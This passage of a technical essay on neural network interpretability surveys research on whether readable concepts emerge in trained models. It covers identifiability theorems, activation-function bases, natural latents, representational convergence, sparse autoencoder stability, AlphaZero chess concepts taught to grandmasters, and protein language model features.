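The labels need not be meaningful. In a related theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, each training image is its own class, and the network has to recognise altered copies of it. The classes don't depend on human categories, although the designer chooses the alterations. The theorem strongly supports the view that feedback on outputs can organise the inside of a network.

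The experimental results match the theorem most closely when the setting fits its assumptions. On synthetic data with 100 classes, a linear map from the hidden layer explained 99.8 percent of the variation when there were five factors, but 82.1 percent when there were twenty. With five factors and very tightly clustered classes, it explained only 65.5 percent. In pictures of simple 3D shapes, the correlation between an object's true size and a linear estimate of it was 0.21 when the estimate was made from raw pixels and 0.99 when it was made from the hidden layer of a convolutional network. For photographs, Reizinger and colleagues could predict most of the human-annotated properties they used better than chance from standard classifiers. They could also predict some of these properties, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, from the pixels or from an untrained network.

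That last result limits what a successful linear readout can show. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that several lines of theory predict that, as the number of dimensions grows, trained and random networks become equally good for linear decoding. A probe that finds brightness in a wide layer may succeed because the layer is wide.

The condition of perfect training also matters, because no real network reaches the exact optimum. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output probabilities are nearly the same but whose representations are very different and not linearly related. A low loss therefore does not by itself guarantee that the hidden layer is close to linear in the factors.

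Even a perfect result of this kind does not guarantee readable units, because the disc network whose units mixed brightness and radius would satisfy the theorem. The theorem reduces the non-linear problem to the linear one, where rotation was the obstacle.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose untangling the linear mixture with sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. Suppose the world has N possible factors, of which at most K are present at once. The factors can be recovered with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds roughly K·log(N/K), ignoring a constant. With a million factors and 100 present at once, that is about 920 dimensions, well within the width of a large model.

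In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a version for classifiers. The class probabilities may depend on fewer mixtures than there are factors. As long as no two sparse combinations of factors give the same mixtures, the trained network keeps those combinations distinct, and a sparse decoder can recover every factor. Recovery was nearly perfect when the decoder was trained with the true factors. When it had to learn the dictionary without them, the correlation between true and recovered factors was at best about 0.86, with one factor present at a time, and it fell notably as more factors occurred together.

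This is a better reason to use sparse autoencoders than convenience, but the autoencoders in use fall short of the theory. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that a single-layer encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and suggest that this may be one reason different runs produce different dictionaries.

### Rotating the activation function

So far the axes have come from the data. The designer can also supply them by choosing a function such as ReLU, which gives a layer a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues describe this as breaking the symmetry between directions. The symmetry breaking is explicit because the axes are special before training starts.

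A small calculation shows why the rotation trick now fails. A ReLU turns the pair (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating the pair 45 degrees clockwise first gives (0.71, −2.12), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Rotating back then gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 0), because the ReLU discards different information after the rotation.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how much this matters in a trained network. They took a small image classifier with 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its activation function, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations. Error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

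The basis therefore matters, but it is not unique. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starts and reordered the units to match as closely as possible. The match did not improve as the networks became wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. So an activation function can make most rotations of a finished network harmful without determining what each unit will do. The rotation experiment also shows only that the weights had adapted to the axes, which could be true whether or not the units were readable.

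A more direct test is to move the axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built small autoencoders in which the activation function, tanh, acts along directions other than the individual units. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions. To see where the activations gathered, Bird swept a narrow cone through the space and counted how many fell inside it at each angle. After training, the count rose and fell in step with the function's directions. Sweeps along random directions and along the units showed no such pattern. The measured layer came before any activation function, so the pattern arose from the influence of later layers during training, not from the function acting directly on those activations.

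Some of these directions looked meaningful. One separated pictures of ships and aeroplanes from pictures of frogs and horses, and Bird suggests it responded to how much sky or water was in view. Bird picked these examples by hand and calls the interpretations subjective.

A companion study removes the special directions instead of moving them. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compares two versions of tanh. The standard one acts on each unit separately. The isotropic one shortens the whole vector and leaves its direction alone:

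f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. On the vector (3, 0) the two agree. On (3, 1), the standard version gives (1.00, 0.76), which turns the vector from 18 degrees to 37, while the isotropic version gives (0.95, 0.32), still at 18 degrees.

Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind on small photographs. Each had 18 hidden units, and only the activation function could favour particular axes. With standard tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them, while with isotropic tanh they stayed spread out. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them as ReLU does, gave a similar contrast. Leaky ReLU and tanh have little in common except that both act on each unit separately, so this is probably the cause. Preliminary results also linked the beams to a higher reconstruction error, so the structure that makes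 these networks easier to describe may also make them less accurate.

Bird concludes that design choices cause activations to align with the axes, and that this alignment is not a spontaneous and fundamental property of deep learning. The activations follow when the designer moves the special directions, and the alignment disappears when the designer removes them. In a space with many dimensions, activations would hardly ever line up with the units by chance.

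### What a defender of emergence can answer

A defender can accept the experiments and still object to the conclusion, because an activation function supplies axes but doesn't determine what they represent. Tanh contains no concept of sky, so if a direction in Bird's autoencoder does respond to sky, that response came from the photographs and the reconstruction error. The designer's choice also leaves many arrangements equally good. In a layer that applies the same function to every unit, swapping any two units can be undone in the next layer, so the design doesn't determine whether unit 3 or unit 12 responds to sky. Bird observes that spontaneous symmetry breaking seems to set the directions early in training, and that later training only refines them. Explicit and spontaneous symmetry breaking therefore both occur in the same network.

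Bird's isotropic networks also have some structure. In autoencoders with three hidden layers, their activations formed more clusters, at angles unrelated to the units. Bird attributes these clusters to the task. A defender would say that this is the purest form of emergent structure, since no design choice pointed to those angles. It is harder to find because nobody knows in advance which angles to check.

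Smoothly spread activations may also contain readable directions. Bird measured where activations are dense, not whether a direction stands for one property. The two sources in the square keep their own directions under any rotation, and one can find them by measuring kurtosis even if no unit lies along them. If a layer is a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors, and has as many dimensions as there are factors, linear ICA can recover them from the activations after training. On this view, the designer's axes just make the units more convenient to read. This argument assumes that such factors exist, and Bird's plots cannot show whether they do. The plots come from small autoencoders, and Bird judged them largely by eye.

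Zhou and Klindt varied both the data and the design. They trained the same kind of classifier on synthetic factors that were either spread over a sphere or sparse and non-negative, with or without a ReLU on the hidden layer. All the networks recovered the factors up to a linear mixture, but only those trained on sparse factors with a ReLU had units that each tracked a single factor.

Their theorem explains why both are necessary, if the network also keeps its activations small. Take two independent factors that are never negative, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and define a code's energy as the sum of its units' average squared activations. A code with one unit per factor has an energy of 4. Rotating that code leaves the energy at 4 but makes some activations negative, which a ReLU cannot output. Other mixtures avoid negative values, such as the units 0.87z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂.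 These have the same variance as the original units, but their energy is 5.73 because overlapping positive activations add up. Non-negativity therefore excludes the rotations and the pressure for low energy excludes the remaining mixtures, which leaves only the code with one unit per factor.

The designer chooses the ReLU and adds pressure for small activations, which can come from weight decay. But the data must come from factors that are never negative, and alignment became much worse when Zhou and Klindt broke that condition. Alignment held up under moderate violations of several other conditions. The theorem also requires exactly as many units as factors, and nobody knows the number of factors for photographs or text. If there are more units than factors, the classification loss leaves the extra dimensions unconstrained. If there are fewer, the best network is generally not linear in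 the factors. In a test with eight factors, non-linear encoders beat linear ones at every width below eight, but not at eight.

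## Whether different learners find the same structure

If the world has a preferred ontology, as Wentworth thinks, learners that study the same world should develop much the same structure, even from different random starting points. People should share much of that structure too, without anyone building human concepts into the learners. If learners instead develop different structures that work equally well, someone who has learned to read one network may have to start again with the next.

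Two networks can agree weakly or strongly. They may hold the same information, treat the same inputs as similar, contain the same directions, or have units that match one for one. A label found in one network carries over directly to another only if their directions or units match.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing the variable itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latents any good model of a system would have to contain in some form. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, they call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

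- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to recover Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Mediation means that Λ includes all the information the parts give about each other, and redundancy means that it includes nothing else. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two well-separated regions share only their temperature, which a thermometer in either one can measure.

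Some systems have no natural latent. An explanatory post, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but one flip is not enough to work out the bias. Anything that can be worked out from one flip is a fact about that flip, and the other two flips do not determine it. If 1,000 flips are divided into two batches of 500, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends partly on how people divide the system.

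### How a magnet acquires a summary

The Ising model represents a magnet as a large grid of tiny magnets, called spins. Each spin points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Without an outside magnetic field, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the system favours neither direction.

If the spins' tendency to line up is weak, distant regions are nearly independent and share almost no information to summarise. If it is strong enough, most spins settle into the same direction. Up and down are equally likely, and small chance differences determine which one it is. This is spontaneous symmetry breaking, and it creates a natural latent, the consensus direction. Any large enough region reveals that direction, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one region by looking at a distant one.

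Suppose 90 percent of the spins match the consensus. A single spin then differs from the consensus one time in ten, but the majority among nine widely separated spins differs from it less than one time in a thousand. A compact region needs more spins to be as reliable, because neighbours tend to be wrong together. The individual spins have no natural latent, since one spin doesn't reliably indicate the consensus and neighbours affect each other directly.

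In this example, symmetry breaking reduces a fact about millions of spins to a single bit, which is useful to anyone who wants to predict one region from another. All observers can agree on that bit because the symmetry breaks in the magnet they are observing. When the symmetry breaks inside a learner, each learner can break it differently. Two networks trained on modular addition are more like two separate magnets, which both have a direction but may point opposite ways. Both networks place numbers on circles, but they may use different frequencies.

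### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. They assume the agents agree on how to divide the system, and that each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Under these assumptions, if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses determines its value.

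Both parts contain the full value of Alice's latent, so they share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that value too.

The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if X₁ alone determines her latent. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine it. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

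The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For comparison, a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of a batch shows whether heads or tails was more common. Predicting one batch's median from the other batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

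The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but it may still be hard to find. Suppose Bob memorises every spin in the left half of the magnet. His memory determines the consensus direction, but he need not have a unit that represents it, and he could store the spins in a scrambled order. Wentworth and Lorell expect limited memory to push real systems towards natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still accounts for the dependence. This is reasonable, but the theorem does not prove it.

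The assumption of equal predictions also matters when a machine knows more than people do. The theorem applies only to parts of the world about which the agents make the same predictions, though they may disagree about others.

### Why months form a circle

Language models often arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often words occur near each other. Its proofs are for simple word-embedding models, which learn only from these frequencies.

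Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Their association is approximately

Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. An embedding model learns the strongest eigenvectors of this table, which are patterns that the table rescales without changing their shape.

In ordinary text, the association between two months depends mostly on the time between them, so March and April have about the same association as September and October. This means that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), where C is the same forwards and backwards and wraps around at the end of the year. Applying the table to a wave with a period of one year gives

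Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12).

The same wave comes out, multiplied by λ. A sine wave is also multiplied by the same λ. Using the cosine and sine as each month's two coordinates puts the twelve months on a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions, and their values of λ are smaller if the association fades steadily with time. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples.

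The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models. But the cosine and sine have the same λ, so the statistics do not determine where January lies on the circle, and two models can learn the same circle with different axes.

The circle also remains when part of the data is removed. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together and removed all the entries for pairs of months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding "May", which is also a common verb) in the right order on a circle. Other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Numbers such as "one" to "seventeen" are not tied to a season and could not restore the circle.

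The time of year behaves much like a natural latent. Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a model in which words are independent once the season is known. A single word may give little information about the season, but many different groups of words are enough to identify it.

This is good evidence that different kinds of model find the same structure in the same text. The models also put the months in the same order as people do. But people wrote the text and invented the twelve-month calendar, so this agreement has the same confound as other evidence from language models. The theory also leaves out the effects of context. In a large language model, for instance, the circle becomes clearer in later layers when the prompt shows that "May" means the month.

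### Geometry from compression and from computation

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that the same correlations can produce different shapes in different networks. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. Interference between features in superposition is usually a nuisance, but it can be useful when words are correlated. For example, the presence of "December" correctly raises the estimate for "Christmas".

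A simpler test used twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. An autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and in separate directions when it had twelve. In the autoencoders trained on text, the circle of months also disappeared as the hidden layer became wider, at a width where the Roman numerals were still arranged in order. Clusters of related words weakened too, but weight decay restored them. Two networks trained on identical data can therefore differ in geometry because their widths or training settings differ.

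Prieto and colleagues attribute the circles in modular addition to the calculation, which needs sines and cosines. Correlations do not explain them, because each pair of numbers appears only once. To illustrate the role of the calculation, they use a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network was not given any coordinates in training, but a linear probe fitted to some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others well (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect).

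The network also used this map. Its accuracy was about 98 percent at first, 93 percent when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and 22 percent when they removed those directions instead, which is about chance for four possible answers. This shows more clearly than the months do that a readable structure can come from regularities in the world. However, the compass labels were human concepts, and they made the north–south and east–west axes special.

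### Convergence between images and text

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extended the idea of convergence to models that learn from different kinds of data. It proposed that as models improve, they converge on the same statistical model of the reality behind their data. An image model would then represent a picture of a dog much as a language model represents the caption "a dog". The name refers to Plato's view that appearances reflect a deeper reality.

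Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger models usually have wider layers, and for a fixed number of inputs, some common measures give wider layers higher scores even when the layers being compared are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances to get a high score by luck. With 12 layers in one model and 24 in the other, the reported score is the best of 288.

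To estimate how much similarity arises by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer had the right captions, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. The corrected score is

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative,

where s is the original score and τ is the level that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is only 0.07.

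Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. The correlation between the language models' ability and a standard measure of overall similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between ability and agreement on which inputs were nearest to each other stayed at about 0.85. The distances between those neighbours did not match across models. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that capable models converge on which things are close to each other.

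This is real agreement between machines, but it is little help to someone who wants to reuse one model's labels on another, because rotating a model's representation leaves every input's neighbours unchanged. The correlation of 0.85 is between agreement and ability, so it doesn't measure how much two models agree. Human text or labels also shaped the language models and some of the vision models.

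Researchers also still disagree about what the models might be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the original hypothesis as an assumption that every observation comes from one hidden space, with a separate process generating each kind of data. Representation learning would then have to reverse those processes, which is the problem that identifiability theorems address.

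*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone cannot show what a representation stands for. If two models both respond to dogs and to leads, which often appear together, that similarity does not show whether the models represent dogs, leads, or a category that includes both. To find out, researchers would need to test how the models use the representation.

### A proof for linear networks

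Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, study deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. This holds even when the networks have different depths and widths, and when their inputs are different invertible linear transformations of the same data.

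It is surprising for different learners to find the same structure, because most of the best solutions do not match. In a linear network, the next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the hidden layer, not just a rotation. Most of these distort the representation without changing the loss.

Stochastic gradient descent still prefers some of these solutions to others. It updates the weights in finite steps, using small random batches of data, and this approximately adds a penalty to the loss:

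L(θ) + cη · E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where θ stands for the weights, η is the step size, c is a constant and ∇ℓ is the gradient on an individual example. When several solutions have the same loss, the penalty favours those with smaller gradients. Under the theorem's conditions, all the favoured solutions match.

For example, suppose two linear networks with one hidden layer learn to output two independent quantities of equal variance, with equal noise in the target outputs. Network A receives the quantities unchanged, and network B receives the second one multiplied by four. The penalty makes both hidden layers represent the two quantities with equal strength. If weight decay determines the solution instead, network A still represents them equally, but network B represents the second quantity twice as strongly as the first. The hidden layers then differ, even though both networks give the same outputs.

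*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) lists six things that can break the match between models' representations, including weight decay, training that stops at a poor solution, differences in what the two data sets contain, and transformations of the target outputs. Ziyin and Chuang note that CKA, which would be 1 for a perfect match, has been measured at around 0.2 for real models.

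In this theorem, the networks match because the training algorithm reaches the same kind of solution each time. Two networks can therefore agree partly because they learned in the same way, not only because of what the world is like. They match only up to a rotation, so labels for individual units in one network would not carry over to the other.

### Autoencoders that disagree about one model

Different training runs of a sparse autoencoder often give different dictionaries, even though the method should be able to recover shared directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. For one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 reappeared across runs. Autoencoders that kept a fixed number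 of features active on each input were less stable than those that used a ReLU and a penalty on activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

These autoencoders were all applied to the same language model, so the result shows that the method can produce different descriptions of one model. It does not show that different models contain different structure. But whole networks can differ too, as did the image classifiers whose units Brown and colleagues tried to match.

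The 30 percent figure also counts rare features as much as important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

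Some of the unstable features still belonged to a structure that all the runs found. Suppose a model represents something in a plane, and one autoencoder describes that plane with a pair of axes while another uses axes turned by 45 degrees. The closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so the dictionaries would share no features under a strict comparison, even though both autoencoders found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed, in an artificial model whose true structure they knew, that autoencoders can recover a shared subspace without recovering the same individual features.

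The circle of months may well have this problem, because it lies in a plane with no preferred axes. Labeling the whole plane "time of year" might work better than looking for a separate meaning in each direction. Even a feature that appears in every run may not match any human concept.

### Agreement with people

The main argument that people also converge on natural latents comes from how they learn words. Three black-or-white pixels can form 8 images, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort those images into "dog" and "not dog". For a one-megabyte image, there are 2 to the power of 2^8,000,000 ways. Labelled examples could never rule out so many possibilities one at a time, yet people usually understand a new word after seeing one to five examples.

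The post *Natural Latents* concludes that people must already have noticed most of the relevant patterns in dogs before they hear the word "dog". Different people see different dogs but mostly agree on what the word means. This suggests that many separate samples of dogs reveal the same general properties, much as separate regions of a magnet reveal the same direction of magnetization.

The argument makes it plausible that people share some candidate concepts, but it does not show that machines have the same ones. A commenter on *Natural Latents* points out that people learn about animals, heads, legs and eyes before they learn "dog", so they have only a few differences left to notice. A machine that had learned different basic concepts might learn different groups just as easily.

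Another commenter doubts that ordinary concepts meet the redundancy condition, because no one can tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The reply was that this is true, and that the right condition for everyday concepts is an active research topic. Requiring that the concept be identifiable from every part is too strict, but it isn't enough to require that the concept be recoverable when one part is missing, because people can still recognise a dog when much more is missing. One idea is to require that the dog be identifiable from most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms, but the simplest version fails because someone could design a code that meets it artificially.

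Human brains offer a more direct comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another view of the reality behind images and text. If people and models converge on the same representation, the factors that make models' representations more similar to each other should also make them more similar to brain activity. A positive result would be evidence that people and models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not that people could read the models, since people cannot fully read their own minds either.

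A concept that people and machines share may still be hard to identify in a model. A commenter on *Natural Latents* notes that if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" is probably one too. A model could represent both, and someone who tested it only on cases where good things also looked good could not tell which direction represented "good" and which represented "looks good".

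## Whether people can learn concepts that only the machine had

People may also lack a concept that machines have, or the reverse. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim of Google DeepMind draws two overlapping circles, M for the concepts that machines have and H for those that people have. The overlap contains the concepts that both have, M − H those that only machines have, and H − M those that only people have.

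Kim compares the gap to the Korean word "jeong", a feeling that is more than liking and less than love. It is never romantic and grows slowly. English has no word for it, but an English speaker can come to understand it by learning a lot about Korean culture. Kim's example from M − H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players still discuss the move, and Kim thinks they can perhaps explain it in hindsight, at great length, but do not know how to apply the idea elsewhere.

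If people can read only what matches concepts they already have, they can never read anything in M − H, the concepts that only the machine has. Chess is a better place to test this than a language model, which learned from human writing. Programs can learn chess without any human games and play it better than any person, and puzzles can show whether a player has learned a new idea.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

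AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random weights. Its network takes in a position and outputs an estimate of who will win and a probability for each legal move. A search uses these outputs to explore continuations before it picks a move. Training pushes the estimate towards the game's actual result, and the probabilities towards the moves the search explored most. This feedback includes no human chess concepts, such as king safety.

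McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether such ideas had formed anyway. They chose concepts that a computer can calculate from a position, many of them from the hand-written scoring rules of the chess program Stockfish. Examples are material (the total value of each side's pieces), mobility, threats and king safety. For each concept they fitted a linear probe,

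ĉ = w · z + b,

where z is the network's activations for a position and ĉ is the probe's guess at the concept's value. A penalty kept most entries of w at zero. By fitting separate probes at different depths and different stages of training, they could map where and when each concept became predictable.

Many concepts became predictable from about 32,000 training steps, early in a run of a million. AlphaZero's opening play also developed rapidly around then. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who studied games from successive stages, found that it grasped material first and later became better at judging king safety and which attacks would succeed. This is good evidence for emergence, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy and was not rewarded for playing like a person.

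A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, or even that it represents that concept rather than a closely related one. For example, the side with more material usually wins, so a probe for material could partly succeed by detecting the network's estimate of who will win. A failed probe does not prove that the concept is absent, since the network might encode it non-linearly.

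Probes also find only the concepts people think to test for. McGrath and colleagues therefore split the activations into recurring factors without labels. They interpreted several factors but left most of those in the later layers unexplained.

A different chess network shows a similar change with depth. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in deeper layers the accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Falling accuracy alone can't establish that, because a network may discard information about the board once it has selected a move.

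### Extracting ideas that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that human concepts don't explain. They define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and assume that the network represents it as a direction in the space of its activations.

Their method starts from AlphaZero's search, which considers many continuations and prefers one. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that line of play than along a worse one. For each candidate they look for a vector v that satisfies

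v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along the worse one. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. Among the vectors that qualify, they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute size, which pushes most entries to zero. (A vector of zeros meets every such inequality, so a working version has to exclude it.)

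Suppose a layer had two units, and the preferred line produced the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 1), while the worse line produced (1, 2) and then (2, 0). The vector (1, 0) qualifies because the preferred line scores higher along it at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step, where the preferred line scores 1 and the worse line scores 2.

Schut and colleagues concentrated on two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The board positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, spanning 728 directions compared with 730 for the human games. The researchers also searched only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points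 apart, disagreed about the best move. Any idea behind such a disagreement was probably one the program had learned late.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

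The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt its vector more accurately at every number of directions they used, which removed another 27.1 percent. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

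The novelty score compares games, which may not show everything the players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it. The comparison also uses only AlphaZero's activations on the human games, so the score can't reflect any human idea that the network doesn't represent.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

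| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). According to Kim, coaches can spend months teaching players at this level one new thing, so the size of the improvement is surprising.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But any set of whole-number changes that fits these results must have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence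 of improvement, though the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

The study also had no comparison group for the grandmasters, though it used training on random positions to control for general improvement in the student networks. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. Or the grandmasters may have learned only that the right answer tends to look strange, and searched harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players of this strength look for non-obvious ideas anyway.

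One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. In an opening position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This trades nine points for six by the usual count, and players normally do it only for an immediate gain. Here it gave White a lasting advantage because the advanced pawn had left Black's king vulnerable, and the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

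The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common.

### Proteins

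Biology offers a larger test because proteins and DNA did not come from human writing, and because databases record much of what biologists know about them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a protein language model processes much as an ordinary language model processes words. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that the model ESM-2 learned by predicting hidden amino acids, about 15 percent of each sequence. Although ESM-2 was trained only on sequences, its activations contain information about a protein's folded shape and function.

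Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer, and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate. They had to decide what counts as a match. One feature responded to only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong, so its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1 percent of the amino acids with that label. The usual combined score,

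F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead calculated recall as the share of domains in which the feature appeared at all, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. They counted a match when F1 was above 0.5.

By this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched one. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. The matches therefore depended on what the model had learned. This is stronger evidence for emergence than a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, because the model's training data contained no names for these concepts.

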